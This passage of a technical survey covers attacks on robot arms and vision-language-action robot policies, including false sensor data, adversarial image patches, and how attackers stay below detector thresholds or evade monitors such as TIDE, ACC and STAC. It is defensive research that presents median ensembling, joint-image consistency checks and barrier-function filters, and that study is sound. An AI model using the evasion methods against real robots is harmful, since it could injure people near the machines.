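| 9 | 1.5 | – | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | – | 3.3, alarm |

The single threshold detects only the spike at step 2. The cumulative sum takes five steps to detect the offset that begins at step 6, and it misses the spike. A spike above 4 mm would trigger both tests, and a steady residual below 1 mm would trigger neither.

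In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues compared the two tests on a room-size water treatment plant where a pump doses acid to control the pH. When they falsified the pH reading, both tests raised an alarm. When they made the pump ignore "off" commands while reporting that it was off, only the cumulative sum did. Most detectors in the earlier work they surveyed tested each residual separately.

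### Stopping a motor command before it runs

These tests react after the plant has moved, which is too late for some abrupt commands. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to predict a command's effect before the robot moves. The work used the Raven II, whose software limited motor current without considering what a command would do to the arm at its present position and speed. The software also applied that limit before sending the command, so it couldn't catch changes made afterwards.

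Before a command reaches the motors, the detector uses a model of the robot to predict where the motors, joints and instrument tip will be one cycle later. If the predicted change exceeds a threshold, the detector withholds the command and puts the robot into an emergency stop. This must all happen within a 1 ms cycle, so the model covers only the three joints that position the instrument and leaves out the four that mainly turn it. One prediction takes about 0.011 ms.

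In tests with false surgeon inputs and false motor torques, the method detected and mitigated malicious commands with an average accuracy of 90%. Accuracy counts both missed attacks and false alarms as errors, so a hospital can't tell from this figure how often the robot would stop unnecessarily. At 1,000 commands a second, wrongly flagging 0.1% of them would mean one false alarm a second.

The detector doesn't have to catch small torque errors immediately. They affected the robot's state only if they lasted more than 64 ms, because the position loop corrected shorter ones.

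### False readings on the return path

The 2016 method can't detect false values on the return path, from the joint sensors back to the controller. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) studied that path and two points on the way to the motors. They used public recordings of a physical Raven II fitted with precise external encoders. Nobody attacked the robot during the recordings, so they added the false values to the data afterwards.

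The tests used three patterns of false change in the reported position: a step that adds the whole deviation at once, a ramp that spreads it over time, and random noise. A neural network scored windows of 30 samples, or 227 ms, using the reported joint positions and motor torques. The table gives the smallest false change at which an altered window scored higher than a clean one 90% of the time. These changes are converted to movement at the instrument tip.

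| Pattern | Smallest deviation by ranking | Smallest deviation at a fixed false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.14 mm | None found |
| Ramp | 1.30 mm | None found |
| Noise | 0.03 mm | None found |

Zhang and colleagues' claim that a step is detectable well below 1 mm, the surgical tolerance in the study, holds only for the ranking test. The ranking results for steps and noise look good against that tolerance, but ranking a pair of windows is much easier than running an alarm. The detector makes about 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 158 false alarms an hour. If the scores of clean and altered windows were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold giving one false alarm an hour would catch only about 2% of the altered windows in the first column. Zhang and colleagues found no workable setting for any pattern at any false-alarm rate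 their data could estimate.

Two simpler detectors show why the choice of comparison matters. One compares each joint's movement with its motor torque and detects a false position report at 0.81 mm. The other compares the desired position with the reported one. It detects an altered torque at 0.53 mm because the arm moves away from its target. It detects an altered target only at 2.85 mm because the servo follows the false target and the mismatch disappears within tens of milliseconds. The 0.53 mm and 2.85 mm figures rely on a model of the servo, since the recordings don't contain how the arm would have moved in response to the altered commands.

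An altered camera image has the same effect as an altered target. The policy outputs a harmful command, but the residual stays small because the arm carries out the command correctly. Detecting this requires checking the policy itself, for example with a monitor that compares successive action chunks, though such a monitor also misses some attacks.

### How an attacker stays below the alarm

An attacker who knows the threshold can choose false readings that avoid detection. Urbina and colleagues worked out the best attack against each test. Against a single threshold, the false reading can differ from the prediction by τ at every step. Against a cumulative sum, it can differ by b at every step once the sum has reached its threshold. With the settings in the worked series, these differences are 3 mm and 1 mm per reading, respectively.

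The estimator makes this worse because it follows the readings. If the tank's sensor suddenly reads 10 mm high, the first residuals are 10, 8 and 6.4 mm, but after ten steps the residual is only 1.1 mm, although the sensor is still 10 mm off. If an attacker instead raises the error by 0.2 mm a second, the residual settles at 0.2/L, or 1 mm. That is easy to miss in ordinary noise, and after ten minutes the reading is 120 mm off.

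The detection rate is no use for evaluating defenses against an attacker who stays undetected, because it is zero by definition. Urbina and colleagues propose measuring how far such an attacker can push the plant per unit of time, and plotting that against the average time between false alarms. They tested this on a water tank that overflows when the real level rises 0.3 m above the reported level. With a single threshold, undetected attacks spilled water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. A cumulative sum prevented spills with about 170 minutes between false alarms.

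One false alarm every 170 minutes is still about eight a day. The figure is rough because it comes from only eight hours of attack-free operation, long enough for about three false alarms. The result still supports using the cumulative sum rather than the single threshold on this tank.

A more accurate model also gives staff more time before an undetected attack causes damage, though it doesn't stop the attack. In the pH experiment, acid damages the plant's membranes and pipes once the water falls below pH 5. Undetected attacks took less than three minutes to bring the water below that level when the detector used a linear model, and over five minutes when it used the best nonlinear one.

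### Steering a robot arm past a chi-squared test

Robot arms are especially vulnerable because of a common way of controlling them. Feedback linearisation calculates the torques that cancel gravity and the forces between moving links, so that each joint responds to a requested acceleration u as

q̈ = u,

where q is the joint angle. This makes the controller easy to design. But a model of this form constrains only acceleration. A joint at 0.3 rad obeys it as well as one at 0.5 rad, and so does a joint turning at constant speed. A false position that moves at constant speed therefore fits the model once the estimator has caught up with it.

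*Dual Rate Control for Security in Cyber-physical Systems* (Naghnaeian, Hirzallah and Voulgaris, 2015) gives the general rule for linear plants. An attacker who alters only the sensors can make the false readings grow without limit and stay hidden if the plant is unstable or integrates its input twice, as these joints do, but not if the plant settles on its own.

*From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence* (Gualandi and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested the weakness on a simulated six-joint arm with a reach of 3 m. The arm was supposed to hold still. The attacker could alter only the position readings but knew the model, the controller and the detector. Without a detector, the attack moved the hand up to 3.58 m from its intended position. With a chi-squared test over the last 100 samples, the attack moved the hand 3.68 m without raising an alarm.

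The threshold also wasn't unusually loose, allowing one false alarm per million samples. The paper gives this rate as one every 0.95 years, but at one sample every 3 ms, a million samples last only 50 minutes.

### Reducing the command as suspicion grows

Gualandi and Papadopoulos's defence adds a second prediction that ignores the sensors:

x̃(k+1) = A x̃(k) + B u(k).

The detector subtracts this prediction from the ordinary estimate and turns the difference into an anomaly score z̃ with the chi-squared formula. The controller then multiplies every requested acceleration by

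f(z̃) = exp(−(z̃/s)^γ).

With their settings, γ is 8 and s is about 120. The scaling keeps 99.9% of a command at a score of 51, 80% at 100, and 0.3% at 150. It doesn't affect the torques that hold the arm up against gravity.

In the simulation, this lowered the largest deviation from 3.68 to 1.5 m and the root-mean-square deviation from 2.2 to 0.82 m. In theory, the defence barely affects normal operation, since noise should push the score past 51 only once every 50 minutes on average, and a score just above that hardly changes the command. But a hand that strays 1.5 m can still hit a person, so the defence does not make the arm safe.

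Its weak point is the second prediction, which ignores the sensors and so slowly drifts from the truth. The controller has to reset it regularly to the ordinary estimate. If an attacker has already shifted that estimate, the reset copies the error into the prediction and the score returns to zero. The simulated attack began immediately after a clean reset.

Scaling down the command also can't slow a joint that is already moving. *Active Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks in Robotic Manipulators* (Gualandi, Larsson and Papadopoulos) therefore adds virtual damping, a braking acceleration against each joint's predicted direction of motion. This braking is g(z̃) times as large as the normal command, within the actuators' limits. The factor g is close to zero in normal operation and rises to 3 as the score grows, so the braking outweighs the command once g exceeds 1.

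They also use the arm's spare joint to change its posture, so the joints have to turn further to move the hand in the suspected direction. The attacker then needs larger false readings to get the same effect. The table gives the deviation of a simulated seven-joint Kinova arm that should have held still during a 15-second attack.

| Defence | Root-mean-square deviation | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
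| None | 0.58 m | 0.88 m |
| Chi-squared test alone | 0.58 m | 0.88 m |
| With virtual damping | 0.27 m | 0.45 m |
| With damping and posture change | 0.19 m | 0.39 m |

In 100 simulated runs without an attack, damping left the average path error unchanged at 0.13 mm. Adding the posture change raised it to 0.19 mm and nearly doubled the joints' average speed, which would add wear on a real arm. Damping therefore seems worth using, while the posture change brings a smaller improvement with greater drawbacks.

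Damping relies on the predicted direction of motion. When that prediction is wrong, damping pushes the joint instead of braking it. During the attack with damping alone, it added 0.05 J and removed 0.14 J by the paper's energy measure. Both studies simulate arms that match the detector's model, apart from random noise. Neither tests how often a real arm, with friction and an uncertain load, would slow down unnecessarily.

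### Setting the threshold

The threshold must keep false stops to a number the site can tolerate and still let the detector react soon enough to prevent harm. The number of false stops depends heavily on how often the detector runs its test. At 1,000 tests a second, it makes 86.4 million decisions a day. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the number of false alarms is as follows.

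| Threshold | At 50 tests a second | At 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 11,700 a day | 233,000 a day |
| 4σ | 270 a day | 5,500 a day |
| 5σ | 2.5 a day | 50 a day |
| 6σ | One in 117 days | One in 6 days |

The familiar 3σ rule is useless here. One false stop a month at 1,000 tests a second requires a threshold of about 6.3σ.

The second number matters for the arm that moves at 0.5 m/s towards a hand 100 mm away and has to start braking within 150 ms. Suppose the detector compares the gripper's measured speed with the speed its commands should produce, and the noise in each comparison is 5 mm/s. A threshold of 6.3σ is then 31 mm/s. The detector catches a violent movement within a millisecond, but an error just below the threshold takes the gripper 16 mm off course in half a second. In the earlier example, 16 mm was enough to press a trapped hand with 140 N.

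Averaging successive residuals reduces the noise, which allows a lower threshold but requires a longer wait. Each row below allows one false stop a month.

| Residuals averaged | Threshold | Longest wait for a large error | Time to stray 16 mm just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 mm/s | 1 ms | 0.5 s |
| 10 | 9.3 mm/s | 10 ms | 1.7 s |
| 100 | 2.7 mm/s | 100 ms | 5.8 s |
| 1,000 | 0.8 mm/s | 1 s | 20 s |

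The third row leaves 50 ms for the stop signal to reach the brakes. The fourth is too slow for the approaching arm, but it would catch a drift that the others miss. A site can run both at once and split the allowance equally between them, which raises the thresholds by only 2–3%. Even with both running, an attacker who knows the settings can move the gripper 16 mm in 20 seconds, so the arm still needs a force limit.

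Successive residuals tend to resemble each other, so averaging removes less noise than the table assumes, and large residuals are more common than the normal distribution predicts. The calculation therefore gives only a starting value, which the site checks by running the detector, with its stop function disconnected, on recordings of ordinary work. To show with 95% confidence that false stops occur less than once a week, the site needs three weeks of recordings with no alarms. The recordings should include start-ups, tool changes and the heaviest loads.

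### Model error, contact and wear

An attacker can hide a malicious command within the part of normal motion that the model can't explain. On the Raven II joint that Zhang and colleagues attacked with steps and noise, movement between samples had a standard deviation of 0.17°. Motor torque explained 56% of the variance, leaving a standard deviation of 0.11° unexplained. Temperature, friction and an unfamiliar load can increase this unexplained motion. A defender can fit separate models for different loads, but must then identify the arm's current load from a source the attacker can't change.

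Contact causes large residuals during legitimate work. If a part exerts a torque of 2 N·m on a robot joint with an inertia of 0.5 kg·m², the joint's acceleration changes by 4 rad/s², which a model of free motion doesn't predict. Raising the threshold during planned contact avoids false stops, but an attacker can wait for that phase to send a harmful command. If the arm has a force sensor, it is better to include the measured contact force in the prediction.

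Cable wear can look like a very slow attack because both cause position errors that grow gradually. Over six hours with a 500 g load, the Raven II's cables stretched enough to put one joint's reported position off by 0.8°. The change within each 227 ms window was about 0.000008°, thousands of times smaller than the noise, so no test on a single window could find it. Zhang and colleagues checked once an hour whether the error against an external encoder agreed with the stretch indicated by two other motors on the same cable. This detected false drift at 0.65 mm, but an attacker who could alter both signals and knew the ratio between them to within 10% could evade the check.

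Frequent recalibration would remove the error from wear, but a system that recalibrates itself from its own readings will also hide a slow attack. Technicians should recalibrate against a physical reference, such as a mechanical stop or a gauge block, and record each correction. They should inspect any joint that needs much larger corrections than its neighbours.

### Sensors that the attacker also controls

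No residual test can detect an attacker who controls the commands and every reading. Naghnaeian and colleagues show that such an attacker can add a false command, calculate the movement it causes, and subtract that movement from the readings. *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks* (Ueda and Blevins, 2024) reports an attack that distorted the path of a physical FANUC arm while the error visible to the controller stayed close to that of a normal run.

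Naghnaeian and colleagues prove that one trustworthy sensor can restore detection if the plant's whole state can be worked out from that sensor and the detector samples it several times for each command. The faster sampling exposes commands whose effects would cancel out at the usual sampling times. The proof covers linear plants and attacks that grow without limit, so noise can still mask a small, bounded error. A robot arm needs an independent encoder on each joint that could cause harm, because one joint's encoder reveals little about the other joints. The encoders need wiring that bypasses the robot's main controller, and the detector needs to run on a separate computer.

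## Repairing commands while the robot moves

An alarm usually stops the robot, so false alarms interrupt production. A repair instead replaces the suspect command, or the image used to compute it, with a better estimate so the robot can keep working. The estimate has to come from a source the attacker hasn't corrupted. Policies that predict action chunks often already have such a source, because they predict the same command several times.

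### Several predictions for one moment

Suppose a policy predicts a chunk of 15 usable commands at every second time step. The chunk from step 86 covers steps 86 to 100, and the chunks from steps 88, 90 and so on up to 100 also cover step 100. When the robot reaches step 100, it therefore has eight predictions for that step's command. It has seven for step 101, because the chunk from step 86 ends at step 100.

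Zhao and colleagues introduced temporal ensembling to use these overlaps. Their controller queries the policy at every step, stores each predicted command under the step it is meant for, and executes the weighted mean

a(t) = Σ wᵢ aᵢ(t) / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−m·i).

Zhao and colleagues count i from the oldest prediction, so the oldest gets the most weight. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, counts from the newest, which gets the most weight instead. At the usual setting of m = 0.01, both versions are close to an ordinary average, since with seven predictions the smallest weight is 94% of the largest.

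### Why the median resists what the mean does not

Suppose an attacker alters two camera images, and the seven predictions for a joint's velocity, newest first, are

1.00, 1.00, 0.20, 0.21, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.20 rad/s.

Sorted, the seven predictions are 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 1.00 and 1.00 rad/s, and the last two are false. The weighted mean is 0.44, about twice any of the five good predictions, while the median is 0.21. If the two false values were 100 instead of 1, the mean would rise to 29 and the median would still be 0.21.

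Jiang proposes executing the median of the predictions instead of the mean, taken separately for each number in the command. Each median stays within the range of the good predictions as long as fewer than half of the predictions are corrupted (2q < M, where M is the number of predictions and q is the number of corrupted ones).

1. Sort the M values from lowest to highest.
2. At most q of the lowest q + 1 values are corrupted, so at least one is good. The value at rank q + 1 is therefore no lower than the lowest good prediction.
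3. By the same argument from the top, the value at rank M − q is no higher than the highest good prediction.
4. Because 2q < M, the middle of the list lies between ranks q + 1 and M − q. If M is even, this holds for both of the middle values that the median averages.

The proof doesn't depend on how extreme the corrupted values are or how the attacker chose them. With seven or eight predictions, the median tolerates three corrupted ones. If four of eight are corrupted, the median can average a good value with a corrupted one, and the guarantee no longer holds.

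The median also delays the response to real events. Suppose a policy predicts a new chunk every 40 ms, and a hand appears in front of the arm. The first prediction that accounts for the hand is "stop", but the six older ones are "continue", so the median rejects the correct prediction as an outlier. The median switches to "stop" only when four of the seven predictions agree, 120 ms after the first. Up to 40 ms may also pass before the policy receives an image showing the hand, so the total delay can reach 160 ms. The arm in the earlier example had to start braking within 150 ms, so a stop signal from a safety sensor has to bypass the median.

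### Tests of the median

Jiang compared the two rules in simulation, mostly on diffusion policies. In three of the four tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube, moves a can into a bin, or fits a square nut on a peg. In the fourth, PushT, a round tool pushes a T-shaped block into place. The attacker knew the policy and the rule for combining its predictions, and altered the images used for several consecutive predictions in each cycle. Both rules faced the same attack from the same starting positions. The table gives the success rates for some of the arm tasks.

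| Task and prediction interval | Predictions attacked | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, every 2 steps | 2 in 7 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Can, every 2 steps | 3 in 7 | 0.335 | 0.675 |
| Can, every 2 steps | 4 in 7 | 0.220 | 0.300 |
| Can, every 4 steps | 1 in 3 | 0.320 | 0.560 |
| Nut, every 2 steps | 3 in 7 | 0.670 | 0.840 |
| Nut, every 2 steps | 5 in 7 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Cube, every 2 steps | 4 in 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

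Across 25 combinations of setup and attack density, the median never had a lower success rate than the mean. It was significantly better in 18, or in 15 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The largest gain, from 0.335 to 0.675, comes from 200 pairs of runs. Only the median succeeded in 78 of those pairs, and only the mean succeeded in 10. Most other combinations had 50 pairs, and repeating one of them changed its result by 0.08, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

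Jiang also checked the guarantee directly. In the 53,704 time steps where some but fewer than half of the predictions were corrupted, the median never left the range of the uncorrupted predictions, while the mean left it in 81–93% of them. When exactly half were corrupted, the median left the range in 71–84% of steps, though by less than the mean did.

The gain comes from using the median, not from changing the weights. In one setting with 50 runs, the median succeeded 88% of the time, while the weighted and unweighted means both succeeded 60% of the time. Executing only the newest prediction succeeded 48% of the time. Executing the medoid, which is the whole prediction closest to all the others, succeeded 94% of the time, but larger tests found no clear difference between the medoid and the median.

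The medoid may still be the better choice for a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. If four predictions are −0.3 and four are +0.3, the median is zero, which steers the robot into the obstacle, while the medoid is −0.3 or +0.3, which steers it to one side. The median command almost never matches a command the policy predicted, because each of its numbers can come from a different chunk. In Jiang's tests the median command stayed close to a predicted one, but those tasks don't require the robot to choose between two routes.

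The median limits slow drift but doesn't remove it, because an attacker can still shift the median within the range of good predictions. Jiang simulated an attacker who replaced the corrupted predictions with whatever values moved the median furthest. With three in seven predictions attacked on the nut task, the success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.835. It fell to 0.650 when the attacker pushed the median in the same direction at every step.

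### Blank frames and ordinary operation

Camera faults can corrupt predictions in the same pattern as an attack. For example, a camera driver that sends blank frames when it times out briefly leaves the policy without a usable image. On the can task, blank frames for two predictions in seven lowered success from 1.00 to 0.510 with the mean, while the median achieved 0.690. At three in seven, success was 0.120 with the mean and 0.185 with the median, and at four in seven both rules failed every time. The median helps less here than against an attack because a policy given blank frames often predicts a wrong command that is still within the normal range.

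On clean images, success was the same with both rules in five of eight setups. Success fell from 1.00 to 0.96 in one setup, and PushT scores rose by 0.07 and 0.02 in the other two. None of these differences was significant. The change takes one line of code, needs no retraining and adds less than 0.3% to the computing time per decision.

The median also helped ACT, the policy of Zhao and colleagues, but only against a weaker attack. The attack used in the other tests reduced ACT to zero success with either rule. When the attacker used a tenth of that computing effort, the median raised success from 0.010 to 0.595 at two in seven. Nobody tested this on a physical robot, where the interval between predictions may also vary.

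### Making the image encoder less sensitive

Another approach is to reduce the effect of a false image on the policy. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrain the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into an internal summary. With E₀ as the original encoder and E as the new one, training minimises

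½‖E(clean) − E₀(clean)‖² + ½‖E(patched) − E₀(clean)‖².

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second pulls the summary of a patched image towards that of the clean one. On OpenVLA in simulation, the method lowered the failure rate under the paper's own patch from 100% to an average of 66%, but raised it by 1.6 percentage points on clean images. The patch still caused failure 91% of the time on the longest tasks.

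Jiang adapted the method to a diffusion policy and tested it against a published patch that stays in view throughout the run. On the can task, the method recovered 44% of the success lost to the patch. When Jiang tuned the patch better without enlarging it, the recovery fell to 7.3%. The retraining had, as intended, reduced the encoder's response to small image changes to between a tenth and a fifth of its former strength. But the attacker's search uses only the direction of that response, not its strength, so it could still find an effective patch.

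These percentages can't be compared directly with the median's results, because the patch affects every prediction and the intermittent attack affects only some. Jiang therefore also tested the retrained encoder against the intermittent attack. At three levels of attacker effort, the encoder recovered 9%, 13% and −11% of the lost success, none clearly different from zero, while the median recovered 75–82%. The median did not help against the published patch, where success was 0.19 under either rule.

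### Errors that every prediction shares

The median fails against that patch because of common-mode corruption, which shifts all the predictions by the same amount. If an attack adds 0.30 rad/s to every prediction in the earlier example, including the two that were wildly wrong, the median rises from 0.21 to 0.51. For any shift b,

median(a₁ + b, …, a_M + b) = median(a₁, …, a_M) + b.

The mean and the medoid shift in the same way. A monitor that looks for disagreement between predictions can't see the shift either, because

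(aᵢ + b) − (aⱼ + b) = aᵢ − aⱼ,

however large b is. A patch fixed in the scene comes close to this case, because it looks much the same in every image and pushes every prediction in a similar way.

Several monitors rely on such disagreement. One is STAC, which Agia (2026) developed in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* to detect ordinary failures. At each prediction, STAC samples many possible chunks and measures how much their distribution differs from that of the previous prediction over the steps they share. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold that 95% of successful runs stayed below. This threshold allows false alarms in up to 5% of normal runs, or up to 50 a day for an arm that makes 1,000 picks a day.

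STAC works well when a failing policy's planned actions change erratically. In tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, for example by confidently taking the wrong action, it caught only 44% of failures. Agia added a vision-language model that watches a video of the run and judges whether the robot is making progress, which raised detection to 93%. But that model took about 14 seconds on average to answer, far too long to prevent a collision.

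Jiang tested two other monitors under a patch that had cut the success rate to 0.04. TIDE compares each new chunk with the plan from temporal ensembling, and ACC compares successive chunks. With thresholds set on 500 clean runs, as the monitors' designers prescribe, TIDE flagged none of the attacked runs and ACC flagged 2%. Both monitors' scores ranked attacked runs above most clean ones, so the patch didn't shift every prediction by exactly the same amount. Lower thresholds might have caught more of the attacked runs, but with more false alarms.

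These monitors can still detect an attack that lasts a long time. When Jiang altered every image separately, the predictions moved in similar directions but by different amounts, and both monitors raised an alarm in 98% of runs on the can task. On the nut task, TIDE raised an alarm in only 30% of runs and ACC in 92%.

### Comparing the image with the arm's own joints

A defence needs a reference outside the policy's outputs to detect a shift that all predictions share. The arm's joint sensors provide one, as long as the attacker can't alter them. Wang, Li and Xu (2026) observed in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* that patches which work across many tasks usually disturb how a VLA sees the robot. Some make part of the background look like a second arm to the policy, and others hide the real arm.

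Their defence uses the joint readings and the camera's calibration to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then finds the image regions that the policy's encoder represents as "robot" and measures how far they are from the expected position. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the defence hides from the encoder the regions that contribute most to the distance, a few at a time, until the distance falls below the threshold or the defence reaches a limit on how much it may hide.

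A physical WidowX arm run by OpenVLA completed 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. The defence detected the patch every time and raised the number of completed trials with the patch to 16 of 20. In simulation, an attacker who knew the detector could evade it only by weakening the patch to about the level of random noise, though this test covered one model and one group of tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their check would miss a patch that changed the policy's perception of the target object but not of the arm.

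*RECLAIM* (2026) also repairs the image for an unmodified VLA, but uses the policy's attention and commands to locate the patch. It raised the success rate from 0% to 53% under one attack and reached 38–55% across four attacks.

### How ActFovea repairs images and commands

ActFovea, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, describe, uses joint readings, images and recent commands together. It runs alongside the policy without changing it, in five steps:

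1. It uses the joint readings and recent commands to calculate where the gripper should appear in each image and which way it should move.
2. It compares this with what the images show, and also checks their timestamps and whether they repeat. The result is a risk score from 0 to 1.
3. Fixed rules decide whether the evidence points to an overlay on the image, a delay, drifting commands or frozen images.
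4. It builds a repaired image where it can, runs the policy on it, and checks the new chunk's direction, size, smoothness and drift.
5. It executes the chunk in full, scales it down, executes only the first part, or sets all motion to zero.

The repair depends on the fault. For a delay, ActFovea shifts the old image so that the gripper appears closer to where the joints say it is. For drifting commands, it leaves the image alone and relies on steps 4 and 5. For a semi-transparent overlay, it estimates the pattern Q and its opacity α from the last clean image, then recovers the original brightness X from the observed brightness P:

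X = (P − αQ) / (1 − α).

If a pixel's true brightness is 100 and an overlay of brightness 200 covers it at 60% opacity, the camera feed shows 160, and the formula gives (160 − 120)/0.4 = 100.

Yu and colleagues tested it with π0 on the 40 LIBERO tasks in simulation, with 2,000 runs for each figure below. The delay kept the images three frames behind the joint readings.

| Method | No disturbance | Drifting commands | Delayed images | Overlay |
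|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 93.0% | 83.1% | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| ActFovea | 93.8% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Shorter chunks only | 91.7% | 89.9% | 70.7% | 32.4% |
| Hold when images look old | 93.1% | 84.9% | 0.0% | 48.5% |
| Fixed smoothing of commands | 82.2% | 70.4% | 70.2% | 30.9% |

ActFovea recovered 94% of the success lost to the overlay, 60% of the loss from delay and 73% of the loss from drift. Executing shorter chunks did nearly as well against drift and is much simpler. Fixed smoothing did worse than no defence in every condition, so a site should measure how smoothing affects ordinary work before adding it to a policy.

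A wrong repair can make a robot fail more often than the attack alone would. When Yu and colleagues removed the rules that identify the type of fault, success under the overlay fell to 41.7%, below the 49.3% of π0 alone. Removing the check on the repaired chunk lowered success most under drift, to 81.9%. Under the overlay, removing it raised success slightly, to 92.1%.

If the images freeze completely, ActFovea has nothing to repair. In all 2,000 runs with a frozen image, it stopped the robot after two further small steps. Without the stopping rule, the robot made 259 more steps on average without new images. Yu and colleagues call stopping the robot in this way safe failure, but the term only means that the arm stops moving, and they don't claim that this prevents collisions.

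### What ActFovea takes for granted

ActFovea needs clean images at the start of a run to use as a reference. If a patterned object is already on the table, it becomes part of that reference. ActFovea also can't protect against an attacker who alters commands after its final check, such as on the cable to the motors. False joint readings would undermine it too, because most of its comparisons depend on those readings.

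The gain of 41 percentage points on the overlay test also comes from a narrow case. The overlay was a fixed, semi-transparent checked pattern that was not designed to mislead the policy, and the repair formula reverses the blending the researchers used to add it. A printed patch is opaque (α = 1), so the formula would divide by zero, and the image would contain no trace of the scene behind the patch to recover. Even at 90% opacity, an error of one brightness step in the camera image becomes an error of ten in the repaired image. Until someone tests ActFovea against an attacker who knows how it works, its results are better evidence about camera and timing faults than about deliberate attacks.

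### How soon a repair has to act

Removing a false image doesn't undo the robot's movement, as the one-time patch in PASA-KV showed. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the chance of recovery falls. They ran OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts chunks of eight commands, on long simulated tasks at 20 commands a second. They removed a patch at different times after it began to affect the commands and let the unmodified policy continue. For comparison, they repeated the runs with command errors of the same size in random directions.

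| Chunks after the patch took effect | Time | Success after a patch | Success after random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 78% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.4 s | 71% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.8 s | 65% | 93% |
| 5 | 2 s | 36% | 90% |

Without an attack, the policy completed every run in this comparison. When the errors kept one random direction throughout the run, its success rate was still 87% after five chunks, so neither the size of the errors nor their persistence explains the damage the patch did. The patch pushed the robot into situations that were especially hard for the policy to recover from.

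Wu and colleagues trained an add-on for the policy on situations that earlier attacks had produced. With the patch still in view, switching on the add-on one chunk after the attack took effect raised success from 7.7% to 47.4%, but switching it on later helped much less. A repair that waits several seconds to confirm an attack may therefore come too late, even if it removes the false image perfectly. The median has an advantage here because it acts on every command and needs no alarm.

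### Choosing a repair

The choice depends mainly on how long the corruption lasts and whether it affects all the predictions alike.

| Pattern | Most suitable repair | What it needs | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single false images or short bursts | Median or medoid of overlapping predictions | Fewer than half of the predictions corrupted | Small pushes within the normal range |
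| Patch in view throughout | Comparison of the image with the joint readings, then hiding the patch | Calibrated camera, honest joint readings | Patches that affect only how the policy sees the target object |
| Images a few frames late | Realigning the image, as in ActFovea | Honest joint readings, some fresh images | Longer or irregular delays |
| Frozen images | Stopping | A machine that can stop safely | Loss of production |
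| Commands that drift within a chunk | Shorter chunks and a check on each chunk | Drift that enters before the check | Drift added on the way to the motors |

The longest burst of corrupted images the median can tolerate depends on how far ahead the chunks reach. With 15 usable commands at 20 per second, a chunk covers 0.75 seconds, so the median is reliable only if the attack corrupts less than about 0.37 seconds of images in any 0.75-second period. Longer chunks let the median tolerate longer bursts but make it respond more slowly to real changes.

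Some policies leave no overlapping predictions to take a median of. OpenVLA predicts one command at a time. π0 predicts 50 but, according to Jiang, normally executes 16 or 25 and discards the rest. If a site kept the discarded commands, executing 25 would give two predictions for each moment, and the median of two values is their average. Executing 16 would give three or four predictions, enough for the median to tolerate one corrupted prediction.

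To tolerate three bad predictions, π0 would have to predict a new chunk after every seven commands, or every 140 ms at 50 commands a second. This is possible, since one pass through the network takes about 73 ms. But the median would then respond to a hand 420 ms after the first prediction that does, and π0's developers found that temporal ensembling lowered the policy's performance. For such a policy, it is better to start by comparing the images with the joint readings. The site can also execute shorter chunks if its tests show that this doesn't reduce the success rate.

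## Replacing unsafe commands and recovering control

A repaired command can still be dangerous. The median of seven good predictions may drive a cart into a wall, because the calculation doesn't use the distance to the wall. A safety filter, placed after the controller, does use that distance. It checks each command against the machine's current state and replaces an unsafe command with a nearby safe one. If the state itself is in doubt, the machine needs a recovery procedure instead.

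### The barrier condition

The designer describes the safe states with a function h(x) that is zero or more in every safe state and negative everywhere else. For a plant that follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the actuators can deliver some command u that gives

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The designer chooses the positive number γ. The condition lets h fall quickly far from danger, where h is large, but not at all at the boundary, where h is zero. If every command meets the condition, h stays at or above its starting value times e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

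At each step, the filter takes the command the controller wants, u_want, and solves a small optimisation:

- minimise ‖u − u_want‖²
- such that ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x)
- and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

Suppose a gripper is 0.1 m from a wall, and the controller commands 0.3 m/s towards the wall and 0.4 m/s along it. If h is the distance to the wall and γ is 2 per second, the gripper may approach at no more than γh = 0.2 m/s. The nearest safe command reduces the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and keeps the 0.4 m/s along the wall, so the work continues.

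A problem with a few commands and constraints usually takes well under a millisecond to solve. On the Franka arm, the solver would still have to finish within the 300 microseconds available in each cycle.

### A cart approaching a wall

A cart's controller usually commands acceleration, so distance alone no longer works as h. The cart may be a safe distance from the wall and moving too fast to stop. If d is the distance, v the speed towards the wall and b the strongest braking, a suitable function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

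h = d − v²/(2b).

Its rate of change is −v − va/b, where a is the commanded acceleration. The barrier condition then becomes

a ≤ −b + bγh/v.

With b = 2 m/s², γ = 2 per second and a speed of 1 m/s, the filter permits the following.

| Distance to the wall | h | Largest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.75 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m | −1.0 m/s² |
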